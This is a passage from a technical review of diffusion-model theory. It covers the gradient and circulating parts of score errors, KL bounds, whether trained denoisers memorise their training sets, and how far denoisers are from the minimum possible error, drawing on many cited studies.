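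With this denoiser, both the stochastic sampler and the deterministic flow generate the right distribution in the limit of small steps. A finite step follows a straight line, so it ends slightly outside the circle. With c = 10, the stochastic sampler needs many steps to get from σ = 1 to zero. Taking 1,000 equal steps in σ² gives each coordinate a variance of about 1.07 instead of 1, and taking 10,000 gives about 1.007.

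### Gradient and circulating parts

Write e(y) for the score error, s(y) − ∇log p_σ(y). It changes the density at a point only through the net flow of probability out of that point, which is proportional to ∇·(p_σ e). (For a vector field v, ∇·v is another way of writing tr ∇v.) The error is harmless if this flow is zero everywhere. Dividing by p_σ gives the condition

∇·e + e·∇log p_σ = 0

In the rotation example both terms are zero. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, derived this condition and proved that any vector field with finite mean square splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder that satisfies it. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, applied the split to the score error:

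e = ∇φ + r, with ∇·(p_σ r) = 0

The gradient part ∇φ moves probability from one place to another. The circulating part r moves points around without changing the density. Integration by parts shows that E[∇φ·r] = −∫ φ ∇·(p_σ r) dy = 0, so the squared errors add up:

E‖e‖² = E‖∇φ‖² + E‖r‖²

How an error splits into a gradient part and a harmless part depends on the density of the noisy data. Suppose the noisy data have variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The density's contours are then ellipses, and a circular rotation carries points across them. The gradient part of the error (−y₂, y₁) is now 0.6(y₂, y₁), which accounts for 36% of the squared error. To be harmless, the motion would have to follow the ellipses.

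### Are trained networks gradients?

The exact score is a gradient, so its Jacobian is symmetric and its integral around any closed loop is zero. Ordinary training enforces neither property. In *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs for both properties. They integrated the learned score around closed loops, including some designed to stay where noisy images are common, and compared opposite entries in random 64 × 64 blocks of the Jacobian. The networks failed both tests, although they generated good images.

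The asymmetry can be small relative to the whole Jacobian. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, measured it on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.0019 for a standard CIFAR-10 network. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) reports that the asymmetry in networks trained on simulated physical systems was nonzero but orders of magnitude smaller than in an untrained network.

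However, the asymmetry does not measure how much harm an error does, since a field can be a gradient and still be the wrong one. Vuong and colleagues suggested that the errors of trained networks are mostly harmless, because the left side of the condition above averaged roughly zero over 256 noisy samples. This is weak evidence, because integration by parts makes that average zero for any smooth error that does not grow too fast, whether or not the error is harmful. The condition has to hold at every point, and they acknowledge that it did not seem to hold for individual samples.

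*Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing* (2023) suggests instead that the non-gradient part of a trained score mixes samples within the thin surface on which the data lie, which would explain why the images still look plausible. But this mixing can change the proportions of different kinds of image unless it also satisfies the condition.

### A bound without the circulating part

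Khelifa and colleagues proved that the circulating part drops out of the upper bound on the KL divergence. Let q_σ be the density of the stochastic sampler's points at noise level σ, and let h = ∇log p_σ − ∇log q_σ. As the sampler lowers the noise variance by a small amount δ, the divergence KL(p_σ‖q_σ) changes by δ times

−½ E‖h‖² − E[e·h]

Since h is itself a gradient, E[r·h] is zero and only ∇φ contributes to the second term. Completing the square turns the expression into

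½ E‖∇φ‖² − ½ E‖∇φ + h‖²

Dropping the second term and adding up the steps gives

KL(p‖q) ≤ ½ ∫ E‖∇φ‖² d(σ²)

Here p is the data distribution and q is the sampler's distribution, both at the small noise level where sampling stops. The proof assumes that the sampler starts from the correct noisy distribution, that the densities are smooth and positive, and that the score grows at most linearly. The standard bound uses the whole error e instead of ∇φ, so the new bound is never larger.

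In the rotation example, the new bound is correctly zero, while the standard bound is 5,100 nats when c = 1 at every noise level up to σ = 10. The variational bound on the log loss is too high by the same amount because it also includes the whole error. A model can therefore have a very poor variational score and still generate perfect samples.

This is consistent with Verdú's identity, which is exact but applies only to a denoiser that is the posterior mean for the same distribution q at every noise level. The score of such a denoiser is ∇log q_σ, so its error is −h, a pure gradient with no circulating part, and the term dropped from the proof is zero.

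For other denoisers, the total error can exceed the KL divergence because of the circulating part, the dropped term, or both. Error can't circulate in one-dimensional data, so in the earlier example of a correction that was 10% too large, the whole gap between the bound and the stochastic sampler's divergence came from the dropped term. Gradient errors at high noise can fade before sampling ends. According to Khelifa and colleagues, which of them survive is an open question.

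### No lower bound from the total error

One might still hope that a very large score error proves that the generated distribution is at least somewhat wrong. Khelifa and colleagues proved that it does not, for data of two or more dimensions. Take any measure of difference between distributions that is zero only when they are equal. Then no strictly increasing function F with F(0) = 0 satisfies

difference between p and q ≥ F(total score error)

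for every possible score error.

The proof constructs a harmless error for a general data distribution. Choose a smooth function ψ that is zero outside a bounded region, and a matrix J that turns vectors by a right angle in two of the coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Let

e = λ J∇ψ / p_σ

Then p_σ e is λJ∇ψ, and ∇·(J∇ψ) is zero because the mixed second derivatives of ψ cancel. The error therefore circulates probability without changing the density. We can make the error as large as we like by increasing λ, and the generated distribution remains correct.

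The theorem shows that large harmless errors are possible. How much of a trained network's error is harmless is an empirical question.

### Estimating the gradient part

The score error involves the unknown true score, so nobody can split it directly. Khelifa and colleagues instead train a second network, called a critic, which returns a single number g(y). They freeze the denoiser and adjust the critic to maximise

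E[2∇g(y)·e(y) − ‖∇g(y)‖²]

The inner product of the circulating part of e with ∇g averages to zero, so the expression equals E‖∇φ‖² − E‖∇φ − ∇g‖². Its largest possible value, reached when ∇g = ∇φ, is E‖∇φ‖², the mean squared size of the gradient part of e.

The unknown e appears only once and is not squared, so one can replace it with (f(y) − x)/σ², the denoising residual divided by σ², whose average for a given y is e(y). The method can then estimate part of the excess error without the unknown minimum error, which would enter only through the square of the residual. It also needs no generated samples, and one evaluation takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

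An imperfect critic underestimates the gradient part, so a low estimate can mean either that the denoiser is good or that the critic is weak. The KL bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold when it is computed from this estimate.

### Experiments with the split

The first test used a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians arranged in a circle, for which the exact scores are known. Khelifa and colleagues added errors with known gradient and circulating parts. They made the circulating part by rotating the true score by 90 degrees, which moves points along the contours of the density. They computed the true KL divergence by solving for the sampler's density on a fine grid.

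Across the errors tested, the new bound had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true divergence, while the standard bound correlated only weakly with it. For purely circulating errors, the divergence was about 0.00001 nats, no more than the numerical error. This confirms the theory, but the errors were artificial. Some corresponded to mixtures with slightly wrong weights and centres, and such errors are close to the case in which the bound is exact.

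The second test used trained networks and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Khelifa and colleagues trained networks of three sizes, with three runs for each, and examined 20 checkpoints per run. At each one they trained a new critic and computed the FID of 5,000 generated images, using features from a clothing classifier instead of Inception-v3. The rank correlations with FID were:

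| Parameters in the denoiser | Total error | Gradient part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.76 million | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
| 3.92 million | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| 6.27 million | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |

The gradient part tracks sample quality better in every row, but for the largest network the advantage is no bigger than the variation between runs. The comparisons are also between checkpoints of the same network, where almost any measure that improves steadily during training would correlate with FID, so they do not show that the gradient part can rank different models.

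On CIFAR-10, Khelifa and colleagues trained a network of about 12.6 million parameters four times. The estimated gradient part of the error fell about a hundredfold during training. The rest rose early, then levelled off and eventually made up nearly all of the error. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient part fell more than a thousandfold, and the rest stayed nearly flat. Training a wider critic for three times as long made no visible difference to the plateau.

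Khelifa and colleagues interpret the plateau as circulating error that training does not remove. But they compute the total error from the denoising residuals and do not mention subtracting the minimum error, which is part of the average squared residual and stays constant during training. Some or most of the plateau may therefore be minimum error, and using a better critic would not reveal this. The early rise on CIFAR-10 does suggest some real circulation, because the minimum error cannot rise. The rank correlations are less vulnerable, because adding the same constant to every checkpoint's error does not change how the checkpoints rank.

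### Should a denoiser be a gradient by design?

A researcher can rule out circulating errors by making the network output an energy and using minus its gradient as the score. The energy is often proportional to ‖y − f(y)‖², where f is an ordinary denoising network. It also gives consistent density ratios at each noise level. However, *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) notes that training takes more computation, because the loss contains the network's gradient, and that the network needs smooth activation functions.

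Unconstrained networks had seemed to perform better in practice. Salimans and Ho (2021), in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, compared the two kinds and found that gradient-constrained networks can do just as well if the structures are comparable. Chao and colleagues used the same kind of energy and got a very different result. They also tried a third option, an unconstrained network with a training penalty on the asymmetry of its Jacobian, which they estimated with random vectors to avoid computing the whole matrix. On CIFAR-10 they found:

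| Network | Log loss | Network evaluations, flow | FID, flow | FID, stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient by design | 5.91 | 343 | 16.66 | 10.97 |
| Unconstrained | 3.46 | 170 | 7.48 | 2.50 |
| Unconstrained with penalty | 3.38 | 124 | 7.21 | 2.48 |

The stochastic sampler used 1,000 evaluations in each case. The results in the first row are probably poor because this form of network is harder to train or less flexible. They cannot mean that gradients are the wrong target, since the true score is itself a gradient.

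The penalty barely changed the FID of the stochastic sampler, but it reduced the number of evaluations the flow needed by 27%. Chao and colleagues also constructed a two-dimensional example in which a score with a rotating error needed more steps than a gradient score with the same total error. Both results fit the rotation example, where circulation is harmless only if the steps are small enough. They are better evidence that circulation slows sampling than that it produces the wrong distribution.

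Horvat and Pfister argue that the debate should have been about whether the gradient part of a score equals the true score, not whether the score is itself a gradient. A score can generate the right distribution without being a gradient, as rotations show. Being a gradient is also not enough, since a score of zero everywhere is a gradient but does not generate the right distribution.

Horvat and Pfister nevertheless recommend gradient networks for studying the local shape of the data, because a circulating error changes the denoiser's Jacobian even when it leaves the distribution unchanged. In the rotation example at σ = 1, the Jacobian should have 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rotation adds −c and c off the diagonal, so the matrix is no longer a posterior covariance divided by σ². They tested this on data from a two-dimensional Gaussian placed in five dimensions. They estimated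 the data's dimension from how the flow stretches a small region of starting noise, and got the correct dimension with a gradient network but not with an unconstrained one. In further tests on spheres and other surfaces, neither more parameters nor a symmetry penalty fixed the unconstrained networks.

Another option is to train an unconstrained denoiser first and extract an energy from it afterwards. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) does this by fitting the gradient of a second network to the score of a pretrained one. In principle, an exact fit removes only a circulating remainder, so the second network would generate the same distribution as the pretrained one.

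## Has the denoiser learned the data distribution or its training set?

The theorems so far compare a denoiser with the posterior mean for the true data distribution p. But training uses only N examples drawn from p. The denoiser with the lowest possible training error differs from that posterior mean, and using it for reverse diffusion generates only training examples.

### The empirical denoiser

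For training examples x₁, …, x_N, the training loss at noise level σ is

(1/N) Σᵢ E‖xᵢ − f(xᵢ + σz)‖²

where the average E is over the noise z. This is the mean squared error for a data distribution that gives each training example probability 1/N. Its minimiser is therefore the posterior mean for that distribution, which is called the empirical denoiser:

f̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) xᵢ

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

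The output is a weighted average of the training examples, and those nearest to y get the most weight. In high dimensions the weights are extremely uneven. Suppose two photographs, each with 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by 0.3 in a typical value. The squared distance between them is about 276. If we add noise with σ = 1 to the first, a person can't see the photograph at all, but the second typically gets only about 10⁻⁶⁰ times the weight of the first.

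Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models*, point out that this minimiser is unique. In ordinary regression, infinitely many functions can pass through the same finite set of training points, and some of them also predict well between those points. In denoising, the noise spreads every training example over the whole space, so the loss determines the best output at every y.

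Reverse diffusion with the empirical denoiser returns each of the N training examples with probability 1/N. If it stops at a small σ, it returns a training example plus noise of that size. A denoiser that reaches the lowest possible training loss has therefore memorised the training set completely. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a network can fit its training data exactly and still do well on new data.

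Suppose the data are standard Gaussian numbers and the training set contains two of them, +1 and −1. At σ = 0.2, the best denoiser is y/1.04, with an error of 0.038. The empirical denoiser is tanh(25y), which sends almost every input to +1 or −1. Its training error is about one millionth, but its error on new data is about 0.40, ten times the error from returning the input unchanged.

As σ approaches zero, the empirical denoiser's error on a new data point approaches the squared distance to the nearest training example rather than zero. The area under its error curve over all γ is therefore infinite, which is consistent with the empirical distribution assigning zero probability to new data.

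### An accurate score that generates copies

The convergence theorems for reverse diffusion guarantee a distribution close to p whenever the score is accurate enough, but they don't rule out copying. In *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, Li, Chen and Li (2024) proved that with enough training examples, the score of the empirical denoiser meets the theorems' accuracy condition with high probability, for any required accuracy and any positive stopping time. Yet its samples are always training examples with a Gaussian blur. In their tests with a two-dimensional Gaussian, the squared score error fell roughly as 1/N, while the samples stayed clustered around the training points.

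The counterexample shows that closeness in distribution does not imply novelty. It doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, which don't cover how a sample relates to the training set. Li and colleagues rely on one of them to show that the blurred training set is close to the data distribution when N is large enough.

"Large enough" is far out of reach for photographs. For Gaussian data, the number of examples in their theorem grows like σ^−(d+4), where σ is the noise level at which sampling stops. With d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, that factor is 10^3,076. (This is a sufficient number, so fewer might do, but the growth with d is exponential.)

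Copying is also less significant than usual with so many examples. If the sampler's distribution is within a small total variation distance of the noisy data distribution, a new data point with the same amount of noise is almost as likely as a generated sample to lie close to a training example. The memorisation that worries people in practice happens with far fewer examples, where the empirical denoiser is very inaccurate on new data.

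### Experiments on faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like the empirical denoiser, using photographs of celebrities' faces reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They trained networks with 7.6 million parameters each on 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images, then measured the denoising error at each noise level on both training images and new ones.

With 1 or 10 training images, the training error was low and fell in proportion to the noise variance. The error on new images (the test error) was high and hardly depended on the noise level. As the training set grew, the training error generally rose and the test error fell. At 1,000 images the test error had started to improve at low noise, and at 100,000 the two errors were practically the same at every noise level.

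With one training image, the empirical denoiser returns that image whatever the input and has no training error. The network couldn't match it even in this case. These networks have no additive constants, so doubling the input doubles the output, and they cannot return a fixed image. They still memorised their training images, so a network can copy without reaching the exact minimum of the loss.

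Kadkhodaie and colleagues then trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of faces and generated an image from each, using the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of images in its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the closest image in either training set. The pattern was the same for bedroom photographs and for a second type of network.

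The agreement was not perfect. From some starting noise, the two networks followed similar paths until about halfway through sampling and then produced different faces.

### What agreement between networks measures

Imagine training the same kind of network on many independent training sets of the same size, and let f̄ be the average of the resulting denoisers. If f₁ and f₂ are two of them, the expected excess error splits into two parts:

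expected excess error = E‖f̄(y) − m(y)‖² + ½ E‖f₁(y) − f₂(y)‖²

The term with f̄ is the squared bias, the error that all such networks share. The other term is the variance, which comes from the particular training set and the randomness of training. The unknown posterior mean m appears only in the bias, so we can measure the variance by comparing two networks, without knowing the best possible denoiser.

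Matched training and test errors are weaker evidence, because they show only that two averages are equal. A network can have equal errors on old and new images and still owe part of its distribution to chance. In the mixture of two scales that Guth and colleagues studied, the relative energy of the two spheres depended on the random initialisation, which affects training and test data alike. Two such networks would disagree. Generation is also a demanding comparison because it applies the denoiser hundreds of times, and small differences can build up into a different image. (One can also compare the log probabilities that two networks give to the same image.)

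Agreement says nothing about the bias, however. Two networks that always return zero agree perfectly, never copy, and have equal training and test errors.

A linear denoiser multiplies the noisy image by a matrix and adds a constant. It can learn only the mean and covariance of the data, so it generates samples from a Gaussian even when the data aren't Gaussian. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained one linear denoiser on photographs of faces and a second on Gaussian samples generated by the first. Given the same noise, the two denoisers produced very similar images despite their different training data.

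A similar effect explains part of the agreement between real networks. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks produced similar images from the same noise, and these images resembled the output of a linear denoiser fitted to the same data. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the two sets had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less. So agreement is partly a sign that both networks have learned the same mean and covariance, which takes far less data than learning the whole distribution.

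They also found that two networks can share a bias. Networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer mostly copied their training images. With 3,000, the generated faces were no closer to the network's own training set than to the other network's, but they looked too much like the average face and had overly smooth textures. Their variance was too low in directions where real faces vary moderately or little. This bias disappeared only at about 30,000 images. Between 3,000 and 30,000, the networks had stopped memorising but had not yet learned the right distribution.

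For linear denoisers, Wang and colleagues can calculate this effect. Averaged over training sets of n images, the fitted denoiser acts like the correct one for a larger noise variance κ, which solves

κ = σ² + (κ/n) tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]

where Σ is the covariance of the data. If the data have variance 1 in every direction and there are as many training images as pixel values, then σ = 0.1 gives κ = 0.105. The denoiser acts as if σ were 0.32, and multiplies its input by 0.905 instead of 0.990. Low-variance directions suffer most, because the denoiser treats more of their variation as noise.

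### Memorisation takes longer than generalisation

Modern networks often have enough parameters to memorise their training sets, and doing so lowers the training loss. One reason they don't is that training usually ends before they memorise the data.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks of 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality, measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. Stopping training between these two points gives good, new images. At these rates, with fewer than about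 330 training images, copies would appear before image quality peaked.

The time before copying began was still proportional to n when every step used the whole training set. So the delay with larger training sets isn't just because the network sees each image less often in a given number of steps. Making the network wider sped up both stages by the same factor.

Bonnaire and colleagues also tracked the training and test losses at a low noise level, σ of about 0.14. Both losses fell together at first. Some time before the first copies appeared, the test loss began to rise while the training loss kept falling. With 32,768 training images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

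Their explanation is that the score of the empirical denoiser has a smooth part, which is close to the true score, and a very irregular part, which pulls inputs towards individual training examples. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. Bonnaire and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. Each component of this network's error decays exponentially at its own rate, and the rates form two separate groups when the network is large enough. Learning the fast components lowers both the training loss and the test loss, in a time that doesn't depend on n. Learning the slow components takes a time proportional to n, and it lowers the training loss but raises the test loss.

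The same pattern holds for much larger networks. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained models of about 500 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 photographs from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training the model with 16,384 photographs as its two losses separated, it produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4. Its FID got worse with further training.

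Favero and colleagues repeated the two-network experiment with 2,048 faces in each set and compared the networks throughout training. The networks produced almost identical images until they began to memorise, and then each network's images became more like its own training set. So the number of images at which a network stops memorising is not fixed. The thresholds of 1,000 or 100,000 in other experiments apply to a particular network and length of training.

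### The optimiser, the sampler and the architecture

According to *Taking a Big Step* (2025), a large learning rate can also prevent memorisation, even when training continues. It keeps the optimiser away from the empirical score, because that function is too irregular. The proof covers two-layer networks and one-dimensional data.

Farghly and colleagues study how much the learned score changes when one training example is replaced by another. If it changes little, the training and test losses must be close. They prove upper bounds on this change for three ordinary features of diffusion models: stopping the sampler at a positive noise level, taking coarse sampling steps, and training by stochastic gradient descent, whose random noise helps keep the change small. Because these are only upper bounds, they show that each feature can limit memorisation but not how much each contributes in a real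 model.

Architecture also affects whether a denoiser learns the data distribution or its training set. Levine and Weiss trained variants of a U-Net, the standard image-denoising network, on the same 1,000 faces. A U-Net shrinks the image in repeated steps, called pooling, and then enlarges it. Each additional pooling step lets an output pixel depend on a larger area of the input.

| Network | Generated images |
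|---|---|
| 4 pooling steps | Mostly copies of training images |
| 3 pooling steps (standard) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| 2 pooling steps | Badly distorted faces |
| 3 pooling steps, fewer channels | Blurred images |
| 3 pooling steps, image edges joined in a loop | Images that ignore where features belong |

The last three networks avoided copying, but none of them generated realistic faces. An architecture that cannot represent the empirical denoiser must learn something else, and whether that is close to the true distribution depends on how well the architecture suits the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues made the same point by applying one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every face. The shuffle leaves the minimum error unchanged, since an ideal denoiser could undo it, but their network did much worse on the shuffled faces than on the originals.

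Levine and Weiss judged the images by eye and trained every network for the same 500 passes through the data. Since larger networks memorise sooner, some of the differences between the networks may reflect how quickly they memorise, and the standard network might have started copying with more training. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that wider networks need larger training sets before they stop copying. Marion and Wu conclude that it is still unclear how capacity, optimisation and architecture interact.

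### Which error to measure

We can't tell from training error whether a denoiser has learned the data distribution or copied its training set, because copying minimises training error. We therefore need to measure the error on held-out data. At low noise, this error is large for the empirical denoiser, as the example with two training points showed.

Training and test errors need to be compared at every noise level. Errors are larger at high noise, so an average over noise levels can hide a growing gap at the low levels where memorisation starts. Such a gap is an early warning, but it doesn't prove that the model is copying its training data. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that models can overfit their training objective and still generate new samples.

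Duplicate images have to be removed before testing for memorisation. If a test image is nearly identical to a training image, a network that has memorised the training image will denoise the test image very well. Duplicates across two training sets can also make two networks that memorise their training images produce similar outputs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed images whose cosine similarity to another image exceeded 0.95, where 1 means identical except for brightness.

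Held-out error is not sensitive to occasional copying. Suppose a model samples from the right distribution 99% of the time and returns a memorised photograph the other 1%. The probability it assigns to everything else is only 1% too low, so the KL divergence of the model from the data is at most about 0.01 nats. By Verdú's identity, the best denoiser for this model's distribution has an integrated excess error on real data of at most about 0.02, which is too small to notice in a benchmark. Anyone concerned about privacy or copyright therefore has to search the generated images for copies.

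Such a search can also miss the "spurious" samples that Pham describes, which appear as a network moves from memorising to generalising. The network generates these samples repeatedly, but they are not in the training set, so finding them requires comparing generated images with each other as well as with the training images.

Models that generate an image to match a given input, such as a small version of the image, need tests on both training inputs and new ones. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes a model that copied the training image when given an 8 by 8 version of it. For a new 8 by 8 input, the model produced new images that matched the input but were nearly identical to one another, so it had not learned the range of images that fit.

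## How can anyone tell how far a denoiser is from the best possible one?

The bounds and identities so far depend on excess error, but a test measures total error. The difference is the minimum error, which nobody knows for photographs. For some purposes, we do not need to know it.

### Comparing two denoisers

As noted earlier, if we test two denoisers on the same data at the same noise level, the one with the lower error is closer on average to the posterior mean. This is because the minimum error cancels from the difference between the errors of any two denoisers f and g:

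MSE(f, σ) − MSE(g, σ) = excess error of f − excess error of g

If denoiser f has a larger error than denoiser g, the excess error of f is at least the difference between their errors, because the excess error of g cannot be negative. Integrating half this difference over γ gives the difference between the two denoisers' upper bounds on the KL divergence. If each denoiser is the posterior mean for one distribution, the same at every noise level, the integral gives the difference between the KL divergences themselves.

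Even with the cancellation, we can't tell how large an improvement is relative to what was possible. Suppose the error per pixel value falls from 0.00200 to 0.00198. The new denoiser has removed half of the excess error if the minimum is 0.00196, but only 2% of it if the minimum is 0.00100.

The data must also be the same, since resizing or cropping the images changes the minimum. The networks can still be compared if one predicts the noise and the other predicts the clean image. Many diffusion networks predict the noise, and multiplying their squared error by σ² gives the image error. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) points out that after this conversion the minimum error is the same for both kinds of network, so any difference between their errors is a difference in excess error.

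### Measuring error without clean images

Stein's formula, which Raphan and Simoncelli used to train denoisers on noisy data, also measures the error of a finished denoiser when no clean images exist, as with many microscope images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove it by writing the mistake as x − f(y) = (y − f(y)) − (y − x). Squaring and averaging gives

MSE(f, σ) = E‖y − f(y)‖² − 2E[(y − x)·(y − f(y))] + σ²d

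Only the middle term involves the clean image. Since y − x is Gaussian noise, integration by parts shows that its average inner product with any smooth function h(y) equals σ²E[tr ∇h(y)]. Taking h(y) = y − f(y) gives the formula stated earlier. The first term, E‖y − f(y)‖², is smallest for a denoiser that returns its input unchanged. The second term, 2σ² E[tr ∇f(y)], accounts for the noise that such a denoiser lets through. To estimate the trace, a researcher can nudge the input in random directions and measure how far the output moves in the same direction.

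The formula gives the total error, so it does not solve the problem of the unknown minimum. It does suggest a test. For the best denoiser, the error equals σ²E[tr ∇f(y)], and we can compute both quantities for any network. If they differ, the network is not optimal. But if they agree, it may still be far from optimal, because their difference is

E[(f(y) − y)·(f(y) − x)]

which is zero whenever making the denoiser's corrections uniformly larger or smaller would not help. A "denoiser" that returns its input unchanged makes no corrections, so it passes the test.

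Researchers have also tried to calculate the minimum error for photographs from assumptions about their structure. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 1* (2012) discusses a bound that Chatterjee and Milanfar published in 2010, which assumes that small image patches fall into clusters. For two richly detailed images, the bound was very close to what BM3D, the standard algorithm of the time, already achieved (PSNRs of 25.61 and 28.94 decibels). This would have left almost no room for improvement on such images. The 2012 paper speculates that the clustering assumption may not be a reasonable basis for a limit.

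### Denoising as shrinkage

We can also test networks on artificial data for which theory can give the minimum error, at least approximately. For images, this theory treats denoising as shrinkage. We write the noisy image as a sum of perpendicular patterns, called a basis, multiply the coefficient of each pattern by a factor between 0 and 1, and add the patterns up again.

Suppose the clean image has coefficient c for some pattern, and we multiply the noisy coefficient by λ. The average squared error is

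(1 − λ)²c² + λ²σ²

where the first part is lost signal and the second is remaining noise. It is smallest at λ = c²/(c² + σ²), where it equals c²σ²/(c² + σ²). This is between half of min(c², σ²) and all of it. Patterns with coefficients well above the noise level therefore cost about σ² each, and the others cost about c² each. If M coefficients exceed the noise level, the total error is roughly

Mσ² + the sum of the other squared coefficients

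The error is low if a few patterns account for most of the image. A real denoiser does not have access to c, but it can come close to this error by keeping only the noisy coefficients that exceed a threshold.

The classical Wiener filter works in a fixed basis of waves. Photographs have most of their energy in slow variations, so the filter shrinks rapid variations most. Kadkhodaie (2024) notes in *Natural Image Densities* that this blurs edges and loses detail. Representing an edge takes many waves, so a basis that follows the edges of the particular image can do better.

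Neural networks appear to use such adaptive bases. Since the networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues have no additive constants, f(y) is exactly the Jacobian at y times y. If the Jacobian is symmetric, which is approximately true of these networks, then

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ(y) (y·eₖ(y)) eₖ(y)

The basis patterns eₖ are the eigenvectors of the Jacobian, and the shrinkage factors λₖ are its eigenvalues. Both depend on the noisy image. The eigenvectors are the oscillating patterns along contours described earlier, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues call geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

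If the basis could adapt without limit, the ideal first pattern would be the clean image itself, and finding that image is the denoising problem itself. The theory is therefore restricted to bases built from a manageable collection of patterns. If a denoiser picks the basis of this kind that best suits the noisy image, its error falls with the noise at the same rate as if it had used the clean image to pick.

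### Images with a known optimum

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 artificial images of 80 by 80 pixels, made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours. A number α measures the smoothness. In the best known bases for such images, called bandlets, the k-th largest squared coefficient falls like k^−(α+1). The number of coefficients above the noise is then of order σ^(−2/(α+1)), and both parts of the error are of order

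σ^(2α/(α+1))

For α = 4 the exponent is 1.6, so reducing the noise tenfold reduces the error about 40-fold. No denoiser can achieve a faster rate on this class of images. The trained networks closely matched the best rate at each smoothness tested, and their eigenvectors resembled bandlets but were more flexible.

This is what Kadkhodaie and colleagues mean by "near-optimal", and it is a weaker condition than a small excess error. The theory ignores constant factors, so a network with twice the minimum error at every noise level would count as near-optimal. Even an error 1% above the minimum at every level makes the integral in the KL bound grow without limit as the noise range extends towards zero.

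The network trained on a single face at varying brightness kept unnecessary patterns, which held its error above the minimum, but the error still fell at the correct rate over most of the noise range. Networks trained on sine waves of varying phase and brightness also kept unnecessary patterns.

On images of disks, the network's error did not even fall at the optimal rate as the noise decreased. Five numbers describe each disk image: two for position, one for size and two for the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise the minimum error is therefore about 5σ², although each image has 6,400 pixels. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched the five ways a disk image can change. But the network also preserved oscillating patterns along the edge and in the background, and it preserved more of them as the noise fell, so the ratio of its error to the minimum grew.

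The minimum possible error is the same for faces with shuffled pixels as for ordinary faces. The excess error of the network trained on shuffled faces is therefore at least its error minus the error of the network trained on ordinary faces. This difference was large, and calculating it requires no theory of faces.

The tests show a bias towards patterns that oscillate along contours and within smooth regions. More training data does not necessarily remove this bias, since it remained even with 100,000 disks, which are plenty for a family described by five numbers. The bias helps when such patterns suit the data, and the good samples from networks trained on photographs suggest that they suit photographs fairly well. But photographs also contain textures and objects, so a good result on smooth artificial images does not establish how close a network is to the minimum error on photographs.

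Sometimes one can prove that a network's error is close to the minimum by comparing it with the error of a denoiser that has extra information. The best such denoiser's error is a lower limit on the minimum, since extra information cannot make the best estimate worse. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) uses data in which many components share a hidden pattern of averages, and its oracle denoiser is given that pattern. With enough components, the pattern can be inferred from the noisy data anyway, so the oracle's error is only slightly below the minimum. The paper proves that a trained transformer's error comes close to the oracle's.

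### Estimating the minimum from a dataset

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, estimate the minimum for real image collections. They use the identity

minimum error = E‖x‖² − E‖m(y)‖²

The first term is a simple average over the images. In the second, the empirical denoiser, which is the weighted average of all N images in the collection, replaces the posterior mean m(y).

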